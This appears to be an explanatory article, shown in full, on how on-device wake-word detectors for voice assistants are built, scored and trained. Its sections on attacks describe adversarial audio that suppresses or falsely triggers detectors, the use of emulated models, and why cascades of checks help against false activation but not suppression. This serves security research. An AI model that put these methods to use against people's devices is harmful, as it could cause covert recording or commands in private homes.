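# Wake-Word Detection on Devices: How the Models Are Built and Trained, and How They Can Be Attacked

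## What a wake-word detector does and how its errors are counted

A wake word is the fixed word or phrase that makes a voice assistant start listening for a command, such as "Alexa" on an Amazon Echo or "Hey Siri" on an iPhone. Wake-word detection is the task of detecting that phrase in a continuous stream of sound. A small neural network on the device, called the detector, does this. It runs all the time, although nobody is calling the device for nearly all of that time. It can wake the device when nobody called, or fail to wake it when somebody did. Both errors happen by accident in ordinary homes, and an attacker can also cause them deliberately.

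Wake-word detection is the always-on form of keyword spotting, the task of finding a few chosen words in sound without transcribing the rest. Wang (2021), in *Wake Word Detection and Its Applications*, points out that keyword spotting usually works offline and can search a finished recording for a word that nobody had in mind when the model was trained. A wake-word detector has a single phrase, chosen by its maker before training, and has to detect it while the sound is still coming in.

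In an article on its "Hey Siri" detector, Apple explains that the detector scores each moment of sound on how well it matches the phrase. When the score passes a threshold, a larger model on the phone checks the same sound, and if the sound passes that check too, the phone sends the recording to the Siri server. The server's full speech recogniser can still find that the words were something else, such as "Hey Seriously", and put the phone back to sleep. In a later article on its voice trigger, Apple adds that the device discards any audio in which the first stage finds no trigger phrase, and that on recent devices the whole chain of checks runs locally.

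Conversation therefore stays on the device until the detector triggers. *To Wake-up or Not to Wake-up* (Saidutta, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2023), a study from Samsung Research America, lists wasted battery and needless recording and uploading among the consequences of a false alarm.

### Why the model has to be small

Listening all day uses power. The iPhone 6 could listen for "Hey Siri" only while it was charging, according to Apple's article on personalising the feature. From the iPhone 6S on, a low-power auxiliary processor did the listening, and the detector could use only a small share of its capacity. Apple says that the detector on the Apple Watch starts only when the wearer raises a wrist, and then gets about 5% of the watch's limited computing power. Chips of this class are slow. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes machine-learning hardware benchmarks, says that typical embedded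 devices run at 10 to 250 megahertz and can run a model on less than 50 milliwatts.

Memory is also limited, because manufacturers include little of it to save money and power. Saidutta and colleagues tested networks with about 13,000 to 2.4 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Running the detector in a data centre would remove these limits, but *Stacked 1D Convolutional Networks for End-To-End Small Footprint Voice Trigger Detection* (Higuchi, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues) gives delay and privacy as the reasons for keeping it on the device. The user expects a response right after the last syllable, and a server could listen for the wake word only if the device streamed the household's conversations to it all day.

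The device also cannot simply run a full speech recogniser and search the transcript. Wang explains that such a system needs a model of speech sounds, a model of language, a large vocabulary and a lot of transcribed speech. While it runs, it keeps track of many competing guesses at the word sequence. Most wake-word systems drop nearly all of this and model very few units, for example one for the wake word and one for all other words. A model this small does not identify the other words and only scores how closely the sound resembles one phrase.

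### Misses and false alarms

The miss rate, which papers usually call the false reject rate, is the share of spoken wake words that the detector fails to accept. False alarms per hour is the number of times the detector fires in an hour of sound that does not contain the wake word. Apple notes that the two measures have different units, since the first is a proportion and the second is a frequency. They therefore cannot give an "equal error rate", the point where the two error rates match, which is a standard summary in speaker verification. Some researchers report one for wake words, but to do so they have to count false alarms as a share of test clips instead of per hour.

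Counting errors requires a convention, because a detector examines overlapping stretches of sound and one spoken word can set it off several times in a row. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (October 2026), for example, moves a 1.5-second window forward in steps of 0.1 seconds and merges neighbouring firings into a single event. A new event can begin only after the score has dropped below the threshold and at least one second has passed since the last detection. The wake word counts as detected only if an event falls between its start and half a second after its end.

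With H for wake words accepted, M for misses and F for false alarms, three further measures follow:

- Precision = H / (H + F), the share of firings that were right.
- Recall = H / (H + M), the share of wake words accepted, which is 1 minus the miss rate.
- F1 = 2H / (2H + F + M), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses, because the detector accepts more mumbled and distant wake words, but it also increases false alarms, because the detector accepts more of every other sound. Plotting the miss rate against false alarms at every threshold gives the detection error trade-off (DET) curve. A better detector's curve lies closer to the corner where both errors are zero.

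Two such curves can cross, in which case neither detector is better at every setting. In *Handling the Alignment for Wake Word Detection*, Ribeiro, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained the same network at Meta with and without labels that mark when each speech sound occurs. The version with labels missed fewer wake words above 0.5 false alarms per hour. At lower false-alarm rates, the version without labels generally did better. When trained on a fifth of the wake-word recordings, it missed 4.95% of wake words at 0.1 false alarms per hour, compared with 7.07% for the version with labels.

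A miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm limit used to measure it, and researchers use different limits. *The 2020 Personalized Voice Trigger Challenge* (2021) allowed one false alarm per hour, and its baseline model missed 2.00% of wake words on one task and 5.11% on the other. The second figure is close to Meta's 4.95%, but Meta's limit was ten times stricter. The wake words and recordings also differed, so the comparison would be loose even at equal limits. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* sets its threshold to allow at most 0.5 false alarms per hour, and *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) compares models at 0.1 per hour. Apple collects thousands of hours of test recordings to estimate rates as low as one false alarm a week.

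### One day of use

Suppose a household says the wake word twenty times a day to a detector with a 5% miss rate and 0.1 false alarms per hour. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, user research finds that people are usually satisfied with about this level of performance, and a 10% miss rate is acceptable for many uses.

The household's detector misses one wake word a day (5% of 20) and accepts the other 19. At one false alarm per ten hours, it also wakes by mistake 2.4 times a day. Precision is 19 / 21.4, or about 89%, so roughly one waking in nine is a mistake. Recall is 95%, and F1 is 38 / 41.4, or about 92%.

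The choice of limit matters a good deal. The table keeps the 19 accepted wake words fixed and changes only the false alarms. This makes the strict settings look better than they are, since a real detector would miss more wake words at those settings.

| False-alarm limit | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per hour | 24 | 44% |
| 0.5 per hour | 12 | 61% |
| 0.1 per hour | 2.4 | 89% |
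| 1 per week | 0.14 | 99% |

Precision also depends on the household. If the family calls the device five times a day instead of twenty, the same detector still produces 2.4 false alarms, but precision falls to about 66% and F1 to about 78%. An F1 score from a laboratory test therefore depends on the mix of wake words and other sound that the testers chose, and does not apply to a home with a different mix. F1 also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) chose it for that reason in *Adversarial Music*, whereas the survey *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) holds that a false alarm is typically much worse than a miss, because it can send private speech to a server. Reporting the miss rate and the false alarms per hour separately lets readers decide how to weigh the two errors.

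### Why "99% accurate" is no recommendation

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Detectors commonly take in a new frame of sound every 10 milliseconds. A detector that decides at every frame makes 100 decisions a second, or 8.64 million a day. If at most 2.4 false alarms a day are acceptable, it can raise a false alarm on only about 3 in every 10 million decisions.

A detector that is right 99% of the time would make 86,400 wrong decisions a day, an average of one per second. Errors come in runs, because neighbouring decisions rest on nearly the same sound. But even if each run lasted half a second and counted as a single event, the device would wake by mistake about 1,700 times a day. A detector that never fires would be wrong only twenty times in 8.64 million decisions, if each of the twenty wake words calls for one positive decision, and would score 99.9998%. High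 accuracy therefore does not show that a detector is usable.

López-Espejo and colleagues make the same point in their survey by comparing two systems on ten words, two of them keywords. The first system catches one keyword and raises one false alarm, while the second answers "no keyword" every time. Both are 80% accurate, but their F1 scores are 0.5 and 0. The survey also partly defends accuracy, because López-Espejo and colleagues found that on test sets where keywords and other words are about equally common, it correlates strongly with F1 measured under more realistic conditions.

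The correlation is not dependable where false alarms are concerned. Saidutta and colleagues compared a small network with a modified version that first asks whether the sound is speech, then whether it resembles a keyword, and only then which keyword it is. With 35 keywords, the original was 90.17% accurate and mistook 13.49% of the other clips for a keyword. The modified version was slightly less accurate, at 89.65%, and its false alarms fell to 1.61%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the one with eight times as many false alarms. And 1.61% is still far too high for a model that listens alone: at ten decisions a second, with each error counted separately, it comes to about 580 false alarms an hour. (A quiet home would produce fewer than test clips full of speech and noise.)

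In MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the keyword-spotting test on separate clips requires 90% accuracy, while the test on streaming audio allows at most eight false positives and eight false negatives.

### What an attacker adds

All of these rates are averages over ordinary sound. A detector that rarely makes errors in ordinary homes may still fail whenever an attacker plays a few seconds of audio chosen to fool it.

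A suppression attack uses sound to keep a device from detecting its wake word, which raises the miss rate. An activation attack uses sound to wake a device when a listener would not hear the wake word, which causes false alarms. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) describes how an attacker can then issue commands to the device without the owner's knowledge. Changing the detection threshold cannot protect against both attacks, because raising it makes activation harder but suppression easier.

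Ordinary noise also makes detectors miss wake words. In the laboratory recordings of *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions*, a detector working from the source microphone missed 26.7% of wake words when the noise had ten times the power of the speech, and 95.3% when it had a hundred times the power. A suppression attack therefore reveals a weakness in the model only if it causes more misses than ordinary sound of the same loudness.

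Adversarial sound is sound that someone has computed or searched for to make a model err. Typically, a program starts with harmless audio and alters it step by step to increase the model's error as much as possible, within limits that keep the result inconspicuous. Ultrasound and laser attacks, such as SurfingAttack and Light Commands (both cited in *Alexa versus Alexa*, 2022), exploit the physics of the microphone rather than errors in the learned model.

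An attacker's access to the model determines how directly they can compute such sound. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can calculate exactly how each change in the sound affects the score. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the design but lacks the weights and the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe whether the device wakes.

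Companies rarely release the weights of commercial detectors, so attackers usually build an emulated model, their own copy of the target based on published descriptions and whatever speech they can get. They have full access to the copy and can run a white-box attack on it. Li and colleagues did this against Alexa and called their attack grey-box because Amazon researchers had published the architecture.

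The plan depends on transfer, meaning that an attack computed on one model also works on another. The sound usually also has to work when a loudspeaker plays it and the device's microphones pick it up, with echoes and distance changing it along the way. Neither is guaranteed. Li and colleagues tested Alexa and Siri with several earlier adversarial sounds, which other researchers had computed against particular speech recognisers, and both assistants still transcribed the speech correctly.

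## How the detector turns sound into a decision

A microphone gives the detector a stream of numbers, each measuring the air pressure at one instant. An iPhone or Apple Watch produces 16,000 of these samples a second, according to AppleInsider's *Apple reveals secret sauce behind 'Hey Siri' detection in latest research paper*. The detector reduces the samples in steps to a single score and wakes the device when the score exceeds a threshold. It cannot simply compare the stream with a stored recording, because the samples differ every time "Alexa" is spoken, even by the same person.

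### From samples to features

The detector first divides the stream into frames, which are short overlapping slices of sound. In Amazon's detector, which Panchapagesan, Sun and colleagues describe in *Multi-task learning and Weighted Cross-entropy for DNN-based Keyword Spotting*, each frame lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second, each frame holds 400 samples and starts 160 samples after the previous one starts, so one second of sound contains 98 complete frames.

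A Fourier transform then measures the amplitude of each frequency in the frame. The detector squares these amplitudes, adds them up within a few dozen frequency bands and takes the logarithm of each sum:

E(t, m) = log Σₖ Hₘ(k) · |X(t, k)|²

Here X(t, k) is the amplitude of frequency k in frame t, and Hₘ(k) is the weight of that frequency in band m. The bands follow the mel scale, a scale of perceived pitch, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The results are the frame's log-mel energies. Meta's detector, which Ribeiro and colleagues trained, uses 80 bands. Smaller detectors use as few as 20, which reduces one second of audio from 16,000 samples to 98 frames × 20 bands = 1,960 numbers.

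The logarithm makes changes in loudness easy to remove. If the speaker moves away and every amplitude halves, every log energy falls by log 4, and subtracting a running average removes most of that change. Kumatani, Panchapagesan and colleagues include this step in Amazon's baseline detector in *Direct Modeling of Raw Audio with DNNs for Wake Word Detection*.

A single frame is too short to identify a speech sound reliably, so the network takes in several at once. Mishchenko, Goren and colleagues describe two Amazon detectors for "Alexa" in *Low-bit quantization and quantization-aware training for small-footprint keyword spotting*. Both stack the current frame with the 20 before it and the 10 after it. With 20 energies per frame, the stack holds 31 × 20 = 620 numbers and covers 325 milliseconds. Because the network needs ten later frames, its score for any moment comes at least a tenth of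 a second late. An isolated second of audio has 98 frames, which make 68 complete stacks and so produce 68 scores, while a continuous stream produces 100 scores a second.

### Smoothing the scores

The networks of Mishchenko and colleagues have two outputs, the probability that the stack belongs to the wake word and the probability that it does not. One high score is weak evidence, since a fragment of "Alexa" also occurs in "election". The detector therefore averages the last w scores and fires when the average exceeds the threshold θ:

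S(t) = [s(t) + s(t−1) + … + s(t−w+1)] / w

fire if S(t) > θ

Suppose w is 30 frames, θ is 0.8, and the score is 0.95 during the wake word and 0 at other times. The average passes the threshold after 26 frames, or about a quarter of a second. A slammed door that produces three or four high scores does not trigger the detector.

Because of this averaging, an attacker must control more frames to wake the device than to suppress a real wake word. With these numbers, waking it from silence requires a high score in 26 of 30 frames, while suppression requires a score of zero in only 5 of every 30, which lowers the average to 0.79. Lowering the threshold narrows this gap, and near 0.5 the two attacks require about the same number of frames.

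### Comparing the wake word with the background

Averaging largely ignores the order of the sounds. An older method, which Amazon and Apple both used alongside neural networks, tracks order with a hidden Markov model. This is a chain of states, each representing a speech sound or part of one, with one probability of staying in a state and another of moving to the next. The chain for "Alexa" follows its six sounds, which speech engineers write as AX, L, EH, K, S and AX.

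For each frame, the network estimates the probability of every state. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable route through the chain. With V(t, j) as the score of the best route that reaches state j at frame t, and a(i, j) as the probability of moving from state i to state j, the rule is:

V(t, j) = log p(xₜ | j) + max{ V(t−1, j) + log a(j, j), V(t−1, j−1) + log a(j−1, j) }

The first option in the braces stays in the same sound and the second moves to the next one, so the chain can fit both slow and fast speakers. The rule uses p(xₜ | j), the probability of the sound given the state, but the network outputs the probability of the state given the sound. Dividing that output by how common the state is in the training data gives p(xₜ | j), apart from a factor that is the same for all states.

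A second model covers everything else. In its simplest form it loops between two states, one for speech and one for non-speech. In Wu, Panchapagesan and colleagues (2018), in *Monophone-based Background Modeling for Two-stage On-device Wake Word Detection*, the Amazon detector fires when the wake-word model explains the sound sufficiently better than the background model does:

Λ = log P(X | wake word) − log P(X | background)

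fire if Λ > θ

Taking the difference protects the decision against changes that affect both models' scores equally. Suppose the wake word lasts 60 frames, with an average log-likelihood of −2.0 per frame under the wake-word model and −2.3 under the background model. The totals are −120 and −138, and Λ is 18. If noise then lowers both averages by 0.5, the totals fall to −150 and −168, but Λ remains 18. Real noise rarely affects the two scores equally, which is one reason detectors still miss wake words in noisy rooms. An attacker can suppress the wake word either by making the speech fit the wake-word model less well or by making the mixture of speech and attack sound fit the background model better.

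Ribeiro and colleagues kept the ordered search but simplified the scoring. Their network scores the nine speech sounds of Meta's wake phrase, along with silence, "unknown" and a blank. The detector then searches a sliding window for the nine sounds in order. When consecutive frames match the same sound, it uses only their highest log-probability instead of their sum, so a drawn-out vowel counts no more than a short one. Their best version missed 4.74% of wake words at 0.1 false alarms per hour.

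### Network designs

The first-stage network of Wu and colleagues takes 20 frames of left context and 10 of right context. It has four hidden layers of 896 or 1,024 units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, and 3.02 to 3.99 million parameters. These totals are consistent with a 620-number input like the one above. With 896 units, the first layer has 620 × 896 weights and the next three have 896 × 896 each, for a total of 2.96 million weights.

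Wu and colleagues changed the background model. A generic "speech" state is a weak competitor for a word like "election", because it fits all speech equally loosely while the wake-word chain fits much of that word well. They replaced it with 44 separate speech and non-speech units, so that the background model could match the actual sounds of other words. This added only 0.13 million parameters. At a 4% miss rate, the complete two-stage system then raised 37% fewer false alarms. Widening the old network from 896 to 1,024 units added 0.82 million parameters and cut false alarms by only about 8%. (Amazon's papers give false alarms only in relative terms and treat the absolute rates as sensitive, so nobody can compare them with Meta's 0.1 per hour.)

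Log-mel energies discard phase (how the waves line up in time within a frame), and their bands are fixed in advance. Kumatani and colleagues, also at Amazon, instead gave the network the raw samples of each 25-millisecond frame. The first layers compress these samples into a short list of numbers through a bottleneck, a layer with few units. The network then stacks the bottleneck outputs of neighbouring frames and classifies them. At nearly the same size as the log-mel network (1.08 million parameters, compared with 1.09 million), the raw-audio network cut the area under the error trade-off curve by about 12%, but only when trained in three stages. With ordinary training, it did worse than the log-mel network. It also needed more data, since the log-mel network stopped improving at about a quarter of the recordings while the raw-audio network continued to improve.

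The difficulty of training led to the next design. Guo, Kumatani and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Delayed Bottleneck Highway Networks Using A DFT Feature for Keyword Spotting*, explain that the deeper raw-audio network easily settles on a poor solution. They built theirs from highway layers, which can pass part of their input through unchanged:

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

H(x) is the output of an ordinary layer, and T(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network also computes from the input. Where the gate is near 0, the layer copies its input, and the error signal used in training can pass back through it nearly unchanged. Guo and colleagues no longer needed the separate training stages, and they replaced the raw samples with the complex output of the Fourier transform, which preserves phase. Their network improved the area under the curve by about 20% over the log-mel network.

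Li and colleagues later rebuilt this design for their attack on Alexa. In their version, four highway layers extract features, a linear bottleneck compresses them, a context window joins neighbouring frames, and six more highway layers classify the result. Guo and colleagues worked on the first-stage network, but their paper alone does not establish that Amazon shipped that network in a particular Echo.

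Convolutional networks also reduce the number of weights, by sliding filters over the log-mel energies and applying the same weights everywhere. A fully connected network has separate weights for every position in the stack, so it has to learn the same "K" again at each one. Each convolutional filter covers a small patch of time and frequency, and later layers combine the patches into longer patterns. *Deep Residual Learning for Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Tang and Lin, 2018) applied residual networks to the task. A residual layer computes y = x + F(x), which gives the error signal a shortcut like a highway layer's but without a gate to compute.

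A convolutional network still wastes work on a continuous stream. If it takes in one second of sound and runs eight times a second, neighbouring inputs overlap by seven-eighths, and the network recomputes nearly everything each time. Running it once a second would avoid this, but the word may then fall across two inputs. Warlewski, Czeczko and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in the Samsung study *Sub-Model Short-Term Memory Convolutions for Keyword Spotting Systems on Device*. They stored each layer's recent results in a buffer and reused them. Because a detector doesn't need a new decision at every frame, they also ran the deeper layers less often, with the first block running at every step, the second at every other step and the third at every fourth.

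Their first network has 27,228 parameters. Each test clip contains one of ten command words or another word, with half a second of silence added at each end.

| Method | Million processor cycles per second | Share of a 196 MHz chip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, once a second | 7.4 | 4% | 49.8% |
| Whole network, eight times a second | 59.4 | 30% | 97.1% |
| Reusing stored results | 16.8 | 9% | 97.1% |
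| Reusing results and running deeper layers less often | 11.4 | 6% | 97.1% |
| Recurrent network of the same size | 10.4 | 5% | 92.0% |

The recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame, was more accurate than the convolutional one on the original one-second clips (95.1% against 93.8%) but less accurate when the clips included silence around the word. A second convolutional network, with 32,900 parameters, reached 95.5% accuracy using 5.4 million cycles per second, 82% fewer than it would need to run in full eight times a second. On average, both networks produced their first correct output more than a tenth of a second before the word ended.

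These are good results for networks a hundred times smaller than the one Wu and colleagues described, but the task was easier. Warlewski and colleagues sorted short clips into eleven classes and did not measure false alarms over hours of household sound. They consider transformers, the architecture behind large language models, too demanding for earbuds and smartwatches. In *Self-supervised speech representation learning for keyword-spotting with light-weight transformers*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used transformers with 330,000 parameters, about ten times as many as Samsung's networks have.

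openWakeWord, an open-source toolkit for building detectors, divides the network into two parts. The larger part is a speech-embedding network that Google trained in advance. It converts stretches of log-mel energies into embeddings, lists of numbers that describe how the sound resembles or differs from other speech. This part is frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same for every wake word. A small network on top of it, called the head, takes the most recent embeddings and produces the score. Adding a wake word requires training only the head, and several heads on one device can share the output of the frozen part. Since anyone can download the frozen part, an attacker starts with most of the weights of any detector built this way.

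### Eight-bit weights

Training normally stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. A detector with 50,000 parameters then takes up 200 kilobytes, and the chip has to do floating-point arithmetic, which small processors do slowly or don't support. Quantisation replaces each weight with a small integer, which can take 256 values if stored in 8 bits or 16 values if stored in 4.

Mishchenko and colleagues quantise each column of a weight matrix separately. For a column whose weights run from min to max, and for b bits, they compute a step size σ and an offset α:

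σ = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

α = max − (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1) · σ

The device stores each weight w as an integer q = round((w − α) / σ) and effectively uses the value qσ + α. Suppose a column of weights runs from −0.50 to 0.52. At 8 bits, σ is 0.004 and α is 0.012, so a weight of 0.3015 becomes 72, which stands for 0.300. At 4 bits, σ is 0.068 and α is 0.044, so the same weight becomes 4, which stands for 0.316, and the rounding error is about ten times larger.

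The usual industry method uses one range for all the weights in a layer, so a single extreme weight widens the steps for every column, even those whose weights are close together. Mishchenko and colleagues also reset the range of each layer's inputs and outputs for every frame of sound, whereas the usual method fixes it in advance. The table shows the increase in area under the error curve compared with the unquantised detector, so lower numbers are better.

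| Detector | 8 bits, one range per layer | 8 bits, range per column | 4 bits, range per column | 4 bits, retrained with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 parameters | 9.3% | 0.9% | 121.6% | 41.0% |
| 250,000 parameters | 7.9% | 1.3% | 163.0% | 19.1% |

For the last column, they applied the rounding near the end of training, so that training could adjust the weights to compensate. The 8-bit detectors used about 35% of the original memory and the 4-bit ones about 20%. The loss of accuracy at 8 bits is small enough to ignore in most products, and Samsung's 2026 networks also use 8 bits. The smaller network needs about 27 kilobytes for its weights and another 9 kilobytes for the stored results.

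The same Amazon detectors also save memory by placing a narrow layer of 39 units, called a bottleneck, before each layer of 128 units. Without bottlenecks, a network with 620 inputs and three 128-unit layers would need about 112,000 weights. The bottlenecks reduce this to about 50,000.

### The second stage on the device

The second stage runs only after the first has fired, so it can use more computation per decision and examine the whole candidate word at once.

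In Wu and colleagues' system, the first stage passes on a summary of the candidate. This summary originally held 67 numbers, including the segment's length and likelihood, and the length and confidence score of each speech sound. With the new background model, they added 308 scores that measure how well each part of the candidate matches each of the 44 background units. A high score for the wrong unit suggests that the speaker said something else. A small network with two layers of 64 units then accepts or rejects the candidate. These sizes imply fewer than 30,000 parameters, less than 1% of the number in the first stage.

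This second stage removed 67% of the first stage's false alarms. Most of the new background model's benefit comes from the richer summary, since the old and new first stages performed almost identically on their own.

The second stage also rejects some real wake words. Wu and colleagues set the first stage to miss about 2% of them. Their poster labels this figure "recall", but a detector with 2% recall would miss nearly every wake word. The complete system missed 4% to 5%, so the second stage must have rejected 2% to 3% of the real wake words that reached it.

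Apple uses a similar arrangement. In *Multi-Task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection*, Sigtia, Clark and colleagues describe a two-stage system for smart speakers, which have to detect the trigger phrase even while playing loud music. Apple's article on the voice trigger describes a system with more stages. The first is a network with a hidden Markov model. A "checker" then examines the sound that triggered the first stage, and a speaker-identification model estimates whether the enrolled user spoke. A final model analyses the user's whole utterance to judge whether it was meant for Siri.

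### The check in the cloud

Amazon checks the wake word again on its servers. According to Wang, Kumar and colleagues in *An Audio-Based Wakeword-Independent Verification System*, a server can correct the device's mistakes because it can run a much larger model and also has the sound that follows the wake word. The device would respond late if it waited for that sound.

Kumar, Rodehorst and colleagues at Amazon tested several such checks in *Building a Robust Word-Level Wakeword Verification Network*. Each check takes in just under two seconds of sound, as 195 frames of 64 log-mel energies. In their best network, a convolutional part extracts short patterns, a recurrent part follows their order, and an attention part gives more weight to the most important moments. At the same low miss rate, this network raised 54.6% fewer false alarms than a two-stage system with a hidden Markov model when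 the device had located the wake word accurately, and 59.9% fewer when it had not. For a purely convolutional network, the reduction was 52.6% with accurate locations but only 31.3% with inaccurate ones, because its training examples always had the wake word in the same position.

A full speech recogniser did worse than nearly all of these, cutting false alarms by only 6.9% with accurate locations. Kumar and colleagues had not adapted it to the wake word, and whenever it transcribed something else, they had to count its confidence as zero. When few misses are allowed, a handful of such cases force the threshold down for all inputs.

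The sound around a wake word can help show whether the word was meant for the device. A wake word in the middle of a sentence often isn't, and Kumar and colleagues count it as a false alarm when someone says "Alexa" to another person or it comes from a television. Wang and colleagues removed the wake word and gave their network only the half-second before it and the half-second after it. They trained the network on "Alexa" and "Echo" and tested it on "Amazon" and "Computer", where it did about as well as networks trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled examples of those words. It did worse when the user paused after the wake word, because its input was then only silence or background noise.

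These results mean that an attacker cannot always get past the server with only a sound resembling "Alexa". The surrounding audio may also have to sound like someone talking to a device.

The available documentation only partly covers how much of this runs in current products. Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, a guide last updated in November 2023 for companies that build Alexa into their own devices, describes the cloud check as a working service. The device sends the wake word, the 500 milliseconds of audio before it, and the speech after it. If the server does not find the wake word, it discards the utterance and sends a StopCapture instruction, which makes the device close the stream. Amazon lists "Alex", "Alexis" and "election" as words that can cause false wakes, and says the check also catches mentions of "Alexa" in Amazon's own commercials. The guide does not name the network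 behind the check, so it may or may not be the one Kumar and colleagues built.

The documented checks for Siri on recent devices are the four local models described above. The account for Google Assistant is second-hand and comes from Wang and colleagues, who cite a 2017 paper in which Google's servers processed the sound with a speech recogniser modified to detect the wake phrase better. Google may have changed this since.

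### Why a chain of checks treats the two attacks differently

A device responds only if every stage accepts the sound. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that an attacker's sound passes the first stage, the second stage and the cloud check, each given that it passed the stages before. An activation attack then succeeds with probability:

P(activation) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃

For suppression, let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the probabilities that each stage rejects a real wake word while the attack sound is playing, again given that the earlier stages accepted it. The wake word fails if any one of them rejects it:

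P(suppression) = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)(1 − m₃)

If an activation sound passes the first stage 90% of the time, the second stage 30% of the time and the cloud check 10% of the time, it fully wakes the assistant in 2.7% of attempts. A suppression sound that makes the first stage miss 90% of wake words keeps the assistant from waking at least 90% of the time. The later stages never receive the missed wake words, so they cannot correct the misses, however good they are, and the attacker does not need to know that these stages exist.

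Manufacturers can therefore make activation harder by adding checks, but none of these checks helps against suppression, and each one adds some misses. The cascade protects against suppression only indirectly. Because the second stage removes most of the false alarms, the manufacturer can set the first stage's threshold low, so a suppression sound has to push the score down further.

The benefit against activation may also be smaller than the published figures. Wu and colleagues measured the 67% reduction on ordinary speech and noise, not on sounds designed to pass. Their second stage works on numbers that the first stage computed, so a sound that closely imitates "Alexa" in the first stage may also produce numbers that the second stage accepts. In the formula, p₂ could then be far above a third. A cloud check that recomputes its features from the recording and examines the surrounding sound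 should be harder to fool this way, although Kumar and colleagues did not test it against an attacker.

Success also depends on what the attacker wants. A sound must pass every stage to make the assistant carry out a command. It only has to pass the stages on the device to make a device with a cloud check send audio from the room to a server, because the device is already streaming when the server begins its check. p₃ then drops out, and the 2.7% in the example rises to 27%.

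Repeated attempts favor activation attacks over suppression attacks. An attacker who can replay an activation sound repeatedly needs only one success, while a suppression sound has to work every time, because someone whose device stays silent will usually call again. If attempts were independent, 25 activation attempts at 2.7% each would succeed at least once about half the time, and a suppression sound that works on 90% of calls would block three in a row about 73% of the time. In practice, attempts are not independent, because the same sound in the same room tends to produce the same result.

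## How detectors are trained when recordings of the wake word are few

A detector learns from labelled recordings, some with the wake word and many more without it. Published work gives conflicting impressions of how many wake-word recordings exist. Li and colleagues, who attacked Alexa in 2019, describe the training data for wake-word detection as "very limited". A year earlier, Wu and colleagues at Amazon had trained a detector for the same word on several thousand hours of far-field speech (speech picked up from across a room), and had about another 30,000 spoken wake words for development and testing.

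Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different groups. Amazon can draw on recordings from devices that customers use every day, while Li and colleagues had 100 recordings that they collected themselves.

### Who lacks recordings

Companies with an established wake word have many recordings of it. Google trained its baseline detector on 3.8 million real recordings of its wake word (Park 2024, *Utilizing TTS Synthesized Data for Efficient Development of Keyword Spotting Model*). Amazon researchers used about ten times as many recordings of "Alexa" as the largest earlier study had of its keyword, and noted that the Echo itself was trained on a different set (Tucker, Wu and colleagues 2016, *Model compression applied to small-footprint keyword spotting*). Meta got its recordings from employees trying out the product and from paid sessions.

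A company launching a new wake word starts with far fewer recordings, because nobody has yet said the word to a device. Gao, Mishchenko and colleagues (2020) studied this case at Amazon in *Towards Data-efficient Modeling for Wake Word Spotting*. They treated "Amazon" as the new word and started from 9,487 recordings, about 10 hours, made close to a microphone in a quiet room. They used a production-grade detector trained on 375 hours for comparison.

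| Data | Wake-word or keyword speech | Other details | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, "Alexa" detector (Wu and colleagues, 2018) | About 30,000 wake words for development and testing | Several thousand hours of far-field training speech | No |
| Amazon, check in the cloud (Kumar and colleagues) | On the order of 1 million training examples, with and without the wake word | On the order of 100,000 more for evaluation | No |
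| Amazon, "Amazon" detector (Gao and colleagues, 2020) | 375 hours, transcribed by people | From far-field devices in real use | No |
| Google (Park, 2024) | 3.8 million recordings | All real speech | No |
| Meta (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) | At most 100 training recordings per speaker | 4,274 speakers | No |
| Apple (Sigtia and colleagues, 2020) | A small set of examples that an earlier detector found hard | A much larger set of transcribed general speech | No |
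| Speech Commands (2017) | 80,000 clips of 35 words | About 2,300 clips per word | Yes |
| Hey Snips | Recordings of one wake phrase | Used in 2026 to test personalised detectors | Yes |
| Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus | Single words in many languages | Used in 2026 for pretraining | Yes |

The units in the table are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues' recordings last 3.86 seconds on average, but in Tucker and colleagues' data the word "Alexa" lasts only about 0.7 seconds. If "Amazon" takes about as long, the 10 hours contain less than 2 hours of the wake word itself. At an average of 3.86 seconds each, the 375 hours would be roughly 350,000 recordings. The several thousand hours used to train the "Alexa" detector can't be converted this way, because Wu and colleagues also trained their network to transcribe general speech.

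A company with millions of English recordings may have almost none from a country where it has not yet sold a device. Alumäe, Tsakalidis and Schwartz (2016), in *Improved Multilingual Training of Stacked Neural Network Acoustic Models*, addressed this shortage for speech recognition and keyword spotting by training on several languages at once. They scaled the training examples to balance languages with very different amounts of data. The network can then learn shared sounds from the languages with more data, but it still needs local recordings to learn how people in that country pronounce the wake word.

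Researchers outside the companies that make wake-word detectors have the fewest recordings to train on. Warden (2017), in *Launching the Speech Commands Dataset*, said Google released the dataset partly because few free datasets suited simple keyword detection. Its 35 words include no commercial wake word, so a network trained only on this dataset can learn to tell short words apart but not to detect "Alexa".

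The number of recordings needed depends on the task and the network. *Synth4Kws* (2024), a study from Google, started with a model trained only on synthetic speech and added as many as 5 million real recordings. Interpolating between the results suggests that the model needed about 700,000 recordings to reach an equal error rate of 5%. It had to detect whatever phrase a user chose, which is harder than detecting one fixed word. For an established wake word, the size of the network may limit a detector more than the supply of speech, since Amazon's log-mel network did no better with all its recordings than with about a quarter of them.

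### Pretraining on general speech

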